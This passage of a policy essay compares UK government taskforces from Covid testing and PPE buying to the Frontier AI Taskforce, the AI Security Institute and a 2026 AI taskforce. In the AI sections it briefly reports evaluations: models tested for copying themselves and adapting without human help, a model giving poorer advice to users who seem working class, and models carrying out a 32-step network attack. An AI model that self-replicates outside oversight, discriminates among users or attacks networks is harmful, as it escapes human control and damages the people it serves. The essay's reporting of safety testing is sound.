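The problem was partly that testing and tracing is harder than buying vaccines. A vaccine buyer deals with a few companies, but contact tracing works only if millions of people answer the phone and stay at home. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), Hallett found that Britain lacked coordinated laboratory capacity and that people got too little financial and practical help to isolate, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. Direct access to Johnson could have helped secure the money, but Harding's programme could not make people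 cooperate by ordering them to. Sam Freedman's objection that Cummings draws his examples from technical projects instead of social reforms applies here.

Bypassing the existing system may also have made contact tracing worse. An account in The MJ, a local government trade magazine, argues that councils already had contact tracers, local knowledge and public trust, and that ministers should have given them the job much earlier. The magazine is defending its readers, but contact tracing did differ from vaccines. Bingham's appointment brought in people who knew more about vaccines than the officials they worked with, whereas much of the expertise in contact tracing was already in local government, and a new national organisation moved the work away from it.

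Buying protective equipment went wrong in another way. In spring 2020 thousands of firms offered supplies, more than officials could sort through. Officials set up a High Priority Lane, also called the VIP Lane, for offers referred by ministers, MPs and senior officials. Public auditors later found that about one in ten suppliers in the lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. In January 2022 the High Court ruled that it was unlawful to give two suppliers preference because they were in the lane, although it thought both would probably have won contracts anyway.

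In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026), Hallett called the lane a "misguided attempt at prioritisation" that nobody should repeat, and traced it to a lack of preparation and too few officials with the right skills. She found no corruption by ministers or officials, but she did find that some offers were treated favourably. The United Kingdom's governments bought about £14.9 billion of protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Both the lane and the taskforce gave some suppliers faster attention than others, but the taskforce chose its suppliers after experts had examined their science and factories, while a place in the lane depended largely on who had recommended the supplier.

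Keenan makes a similar argument in *Government taskforces are not a long-term solution*, a comment she wrote for the Institute for Government, a think tank, in January 2026, after ministers announced a new set of taskforces. She accepts that a direct line to No. 10 and freedom from normal constraints can help, but points out that the same tolerance for risk also produced the scandal over protective equipment. She compares the Vaccine Taskforce with the recovery of the passport office, which came from detailed work on a failing system. In her view, ministers should use taskforces for a few well-defined problems and repair the ordinary system at the same time, because each new taskforce takes up attention that ministers also need for long-term reform.

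The search for Covid drugs gives Cummings a better comparison. In a closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), which is advocacy rather than a finding, one participant argued that the drug programme was slower and more bureaucratic than the vaccine programme because it lacked the same priority and independence, and that people with weak immune systems suffered as a result. But drug research also had one great success through Britain's existing clinical trial network. The RECOVERY trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. By Hallett's account, the drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain by March 2021.

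### Cummings's likely reply

Cummings would probably say that the failures did not follow his model. He never argued that removing rules was enough, and his complaints about 2020 included the lack of trained officials and of anyone with the authority to approve decisions. He could also cite his account of the mass testing team still struggling with the normal hiring rules in September 2020.

His reply works fairly well for protective equipment, where ministers, officials and advisers all pushed offers into a system that could not handle them. But even there, the buying effort may already have had a capable head. At a Public Accounts Committee hearing in January 2021, the chair introduced Emily Lawson as the official who had been responsible for buying protective equipment as well as for vaccines. Lawson's vaccine rollout went well. She had shared the equipment job with many others, so the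 comparison is loose, but it suggests that stocks, data and preparation mattered as well as the person in charge.

Test and Trace is a more serious problem for Cummings. If a "capable head with real authority" means someone whose programme succeeded, no failure could count against the theory. Testing it requires deciding beforehand what the head must have, such as relevant experience, control over staff and money, and access to the prime minister. Harding had that access and a much larger budget than Bingham, who needed ministers' approval for every large contract. The clearest difference in Bingham's favour was her thirty years of investing in new drugs.

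That comparison fits Bingham's explanation better than Cummings's, though the two programmes had such different jobs that it cannot show which explanation is right. It also raises a question about the safeguard Cummings relied on most, the prime minister's power to dismiss the head, because Johnson had the same power over Harding, who stayed in charge of Test and Trace until April 2021.

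## How the model was used for the Frontier AI Taskforce

On 24 April 2023 Sunak's government promised an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems trained on huge amounts of data, such as the one behind ChatGPT. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023), ministers said they had modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce, but they gave it a job closer to industrial policy. It was to invest in computing infrastructure and public procurement, build "sovereign" British capability, and start pilots in public services within six months.

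The AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government, had called for rapid action in December 2022 and made the case again in *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). TIME reported that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the research agency ARIA, then helped design the taskforce. He also advised Sunak and the technology secretary on it while they looked for a permanent chair.

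On 13 June Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published a joint report on AI. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed dissolving the AI Council and strengthening the taskforce by having it report directly to the prime minister. The government had already said in April that the taskforce would report to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, so Blair and Hague presumably wanted it to stop reporting to the technology secretary. It continued to report to both. They also proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI, which is closer to what the taskforce became than anything in the April announcement.

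Five days later the government named Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth had founded the concert listings company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) promised "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, meaning power to act without seeking the usual approvals. But the job had changed, and Hogarth was now to concentrate on safety research before an international summit that autumn.

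Sunak's conversations with the industry may explain the change. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the project to a 2023 meeting at No. 10 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them".

### The first eleven weeks

Hogarth's taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had about 1,500 civil servants. When he arrived in June, only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Rajkumar had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join in April. Hogarth described this in his first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), on 7 September, the day the unit took that name. He wrote that the team's combined experience had passed 50 years in 11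 weeks. In his second *Frontier AI Taskforce* report, he put it at 150 years, with three times as many researchers.

Adding up years of experience makes a small team sound bigger than it was. On 12 September, Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had hired ten people with real frontier expertise (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). That was still quick, given that he said the private sector was offering such people ten times as much to stay.

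He also needed someone who knew how to get things done in Whitehall. Ollie Ilott, who became the taskforce's director, had led the prime minister's domestic private office and, in the first year of the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. His role resembled Nick Elliott's under Bingham. Hogarth praised Ilott's "'General Groves' energy", a reference to the head of the Manhattan Project, whom Cummings admires.

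Outside organisations supplied much of the remaining expertise. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyberattacks. These partnerships helped a team of this size prepare something to present at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November. A week later, Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, described one demonstration to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In it, a model gave less ambitious advice when the wording of a question suggested that the user was working class. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, told the same hearing that much of the early work had not been peer reviewed.

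The Lords had been more sceptical. Baroness Harding, who had run Test and Trace, told Hogarth during questioning, "I have been in your shoes". She noted that his advisory board included the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio but no ethicist, and she doubted that AI researchers alone could design safeguards. Hogarth replied that he had also brought in national security experts, and that trying to do everything at once usually means doing nothing. Harding also pointed out that £100 million "does buy you quite a lot of" researchers, after he said the money was going mainly on recruiting them.

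### How much of the model carried over

There is no record of Cummings designing or endorsing the AI taskforce. People and institutions he had worked with were involved in small ways. Marc Warner, who had spoken to him in early 2020 about a Manhattan Project for vaccines, was quoted in the government's press release welcoming the £100 million, and the data science team that Cummings had set up in No. 10 helped Hogarth's researchers with computing. But in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, published on 15 November 2023, Cummings complained that the state had failed to spread the Vaccine Taskforce's lessons. He said that Sunak was "trying to make the old system work", and that even General Groves would fail as prime minister if he did the job that way.

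Sunak's government had by then been saying for more than six months that it was applying those lessons. It had copied some parts of the model much more fully than others:

| | Vaccine Taskforce | Frontier AI Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, unpaid | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, unpaid |
| Chair reported to | Prime minister | Prime minister and technology secretary |
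| Hiring | Outside experts, with civil servants in about three-fifths of full-time posts | AI researchers from universities and companies, with a civil service team |
| Money | £5.2 billion budget | £100 million over two years |
| Spending rules | Raised limits and a single panel of ministers | Normal Treasury controls |
| Hold over companies | Contracts | Voluntary agreements |
| Measure of success | Doses secured | No agreed number |

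The double reporting line probably mattered least. Hogarth told the Lords that his instructions were to answer to both ministers and build a research team fast, and he did not complain that the ministers made conflicting demands. Bingham also had to deal with a departmental minister, Sharma, who was responsible for vaccines in BEIS.

The government's promise of delegated authority is harder to reconcile with what happened. According to a background note in Hogarth's first report, the taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's most senior official was accountable for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and staff came under the normal rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs after leaving. Hogarth may not have needed the faster spending rules that Bingham got, because his whole budget of £100 million was less than the £150 million the Vaccine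 Taskforce could eventually commit to a single investment without going to the ministers' panel. His early hiring suggests that a prime minister's backing and a fixed summit date can speed up work even without exemptions from the usual rules, at least for a team of ten.

The Frontier AI Taskforce had only a faint equivalent of parallel building. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and that he expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on models due in 2024. Nobody could say in advance what those models would be able to do, so hiring testers before anyone knew whether they were dangerous was the same kind of bet as paying for an unproven vaccine. But the government risked little, because if the models had turned out harmless, it could have used the AI researchers elsewhere.

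It was much less clear what the Frontier AI Taskforce was supposed to produce. Bingham could count the doses she had ordered, and a trial would show whether they worked. Hogarth told the Lords his main aim was "state capacity", meaning enough expertise inside government to check the companies' claims about safety. Asked what the public would get for its money, he said he would feel he had done a good job if the average British person felt safer and saw some benefit in daily life. Either result would be hard to attribute to the taskforce. People might feel safer, for example, because they had stopped reading about AI. Even the number of tests completed would be a poor measure of success because, as Mian told MPs, researchers were still learning how to evaluate models.

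The taskforce also needed access to companies' models, which it could not buy. Several developers agreed in June 2023 to give it early or priority access, and at the summit nine companies agreed to let governments test new models for extreme risks before release. Clifford told MPs that this was not a law and that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The detailed access agreements with the three leading companies were still under negotiation. Britain had not asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because Clifford thought testers needed only the same form of access as the public would have.

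The companies had a reason to cooperate. Clifford argued that they could not test properly for the worst cyber and biological threats without the secret knowledge that governments hold. But he also thought their consent might not last. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and he expected much stronger commercial pressure to release the next version early. Delay hurts a company most in a close race, so a voluntary system may be weakest when governments most need it. Sunak accepted that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary in time, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* (2023).

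### Objections to the haste

The day after Hogarth's appointment, the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells asked in *What's the rush* (2023) whether the government was taking the comparison with vaccines too far. He did not question Hogarth's suitability, but he found no sign of an open process for choosing him. He was more alarmed that Hogarth had used Twitter and a Google Form to invite people to get involved in a project with up to £100 million to spend. He thought this could lead to breaches of the rules on procurement, subsidies or recruitment, depending on whether firms or individuals replied, and he wondered what records anyone would keep.

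Sanchez-Graells also noted that the taskforce's purpose had moved in under two months from British capability and public services to safety research. He doubted that the money would cover both. He thought the only reason to hurry was Sunak's wish to host a summit before an election, and he feared another set of inquiries like those into protective equipment.

Johnson had also picked Bingham without open competition, but thousands of people were dying and the harm from a few weeks' delay was obvious. In June 2023 the harm from taking time to advertise the post was much harder to see. The warning about procurement is weaker, because collecting names on a form is not the same as awarding contracts, and Sanchez-Graells was describing what might go wrong, not an actual breach. Keeping the taskforce under normal Treasury controls also reduced the danger.

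He did not raise Hogarth's own investments, but Baroness Stowell, the chair of the Lords committee, did. When the government appointed Hogarth, it said he would sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or tools to make them safe, and that there would be regular checks as the taskforce's work changed. Hogarth told the committee he had gone through every investment with DSIT's permanent secretary, Sarah Munby. Stowell suggested that the department publish the steps it had taken. Hogarth welcomed the idea but thought it should wait until everything was finished, so the arrangements were evidently still incomplete almost three months after he started.

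The sales cost Hogarth a great deal. He had been an early backer of Anthropic, whose value rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026, according to the New York Times. Experts with no stake in a field this small are rare, as Bingham's appointment had also shown, and few experts would accept such terms for an unpaid job.

### What became of the taskforce

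In November 2023 the taskforce became a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. The IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* (2023) reported that the government presented this as an evolution of the taskforce and kept Hogarth as chair. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The institute has survived two changes of prime minister, whereas Cummings's account of decay implies that Whitehall should have weakened it once Sunak was gone. Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported, but by May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees and Hogarth was still its chair. Mian told MPs in 2023 that the government would continue the initial funding of £50 million a year to the end of the decade. Seven years at that rate would come to £350 million, and the New York Times put the government's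 backing at £360 million.

The institute's researchers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, the newspaper reported, and they pass their findings to the companies so that the companies can fix the gaps. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. That spring it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would normally need 20 hours.

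This is evidence that Whitehall does not absorb every special unit, but it is not a clean test of Cummings's explanation, because he describes officials taking back exemptions and Hogarth's taskforce had few. The institute also kept a connection to No. 10 through Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and AI adviser to Keir Starmer, prime minister until July 2026. Cummings could reasonably say that she gave it some of the protection he thinks such units need.

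Ordinary government pay rules still limit what the institute can offer. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn at most £145,000, and many have turned down packages worth millions from AI companies. Even if all 100 employees earned the maximum, their salaries would cost £14.5 million a year, well under a third of the original rate of funding. The institute could probably afford to pay some of them more, but a government pay scale makes that difficult to justify to the rest of the civil service.

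The institute's dependence on others' consent has proved more serious. In May 2026 it still had no regulatory power, and its researchers did not learn how companies had trained their best models. The following month Donald Trump imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which cut off British users for three weeks. *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* (Coleman and Lawrence, 2026) reports that the institute lost access too. Clifford had worried in 2023 that a company might stop cooperating, but this time a foreign government blocked access, and no arrangement between the institute and Whitehall could have prevented it.

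### The taskforces of 2026

Ministers returned to the model in January 2026, when they announced a set of taskforces, which prompted Keenan's warning about relying on them. They planned to hire from within the civil service. This would leave out a leader from outside who knows the field better than officials do, the part of the original model on which Cummings and Bingham most clearly agree.

The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce followed on 24 July, under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Its chair is Lord (Patrick) Vallance, who had proposed the Vaccine Taskforce to Cummings six years earlier. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) credits Vallance with leading the Vaccine Taskforce and "delivering the UK's vaccination programme". This overstates his role, since he led it for only a few weeks before Bingham took over, and the NHS gave the injections.

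In the same announcement, ministers concluded that an "empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can achieve extraordinary things. Their own arrangement is not very clear. Vallance reports to Burnham, but the taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who is also supposed to lead it. It sits with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Ilott, who ran Hogarth's civil service team, is to head the unit, according to Coleman and Lawrence. If it fails, at least four people could plausibly say that someone else was in charge. The Vaccine Taskforce's formal reporting lines were similarly confused, but everyone knew to call Bingham.

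Markson (2026) reported in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* that the government is abolishing DSIT and moving responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the same office as the new taskforce. The move brings the institute closer to Burnham. It also places the institute beside a larger project with different aims. The taskforce's job is to direct the government's AI strategy and get public services to use AI, which is close to what ministers had wanted from the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, before its focus shifted to safety.

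A central unit may be poorly suited to changing what hospitals, schools and benefit offices do. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who appeared beside Hogarth at the Lords hearing in 2023, said an organisation can take in new technology by putting experts among the people who do the everyday work, as he had seen at Amazon, or by gathering them in a separate central group. He thought a central group learns faster but struggles to pass on what it knows. Hogarth could tolerate that weakness because his researchers did most of their work themselves. Vallance needs those public services to change, which puts him closer to Harding's position at Test and Trace than to Bingham's.

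Callum Coleman and Ed Lawrence, a former Treasury adviser, welcome the taskforce but think that getting Whitehall to use more AI would be too small an ambition. They want it to secure a lasting guarantee of British access to the most advanced models before the next general election. In exchange, Britain would offer American companies sites and power for data centres. It would also build enough computing capacity of its own to keep critical services running if that access stopped. They also want the taskforce to publish targets for computing and power within six months, which would give Vallance measurable goals, as Bingham had.

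To achieve this, they want him to be able to direct other departments, including those responsible for energy and housing. They present this as a lesson from the Vaccine Taskforce, which they say had "sweeping powers", but Bingham could not give orders to any department. She needed companies to sign contracts and ministers to approve them quickly. Connecting a data centre to the grid involves planning authorities, an energy regulator and a queue of other applicants, so Vallance might well need the stronger powers. But ministers would be trying something new, without evidence from 2020 that it works.
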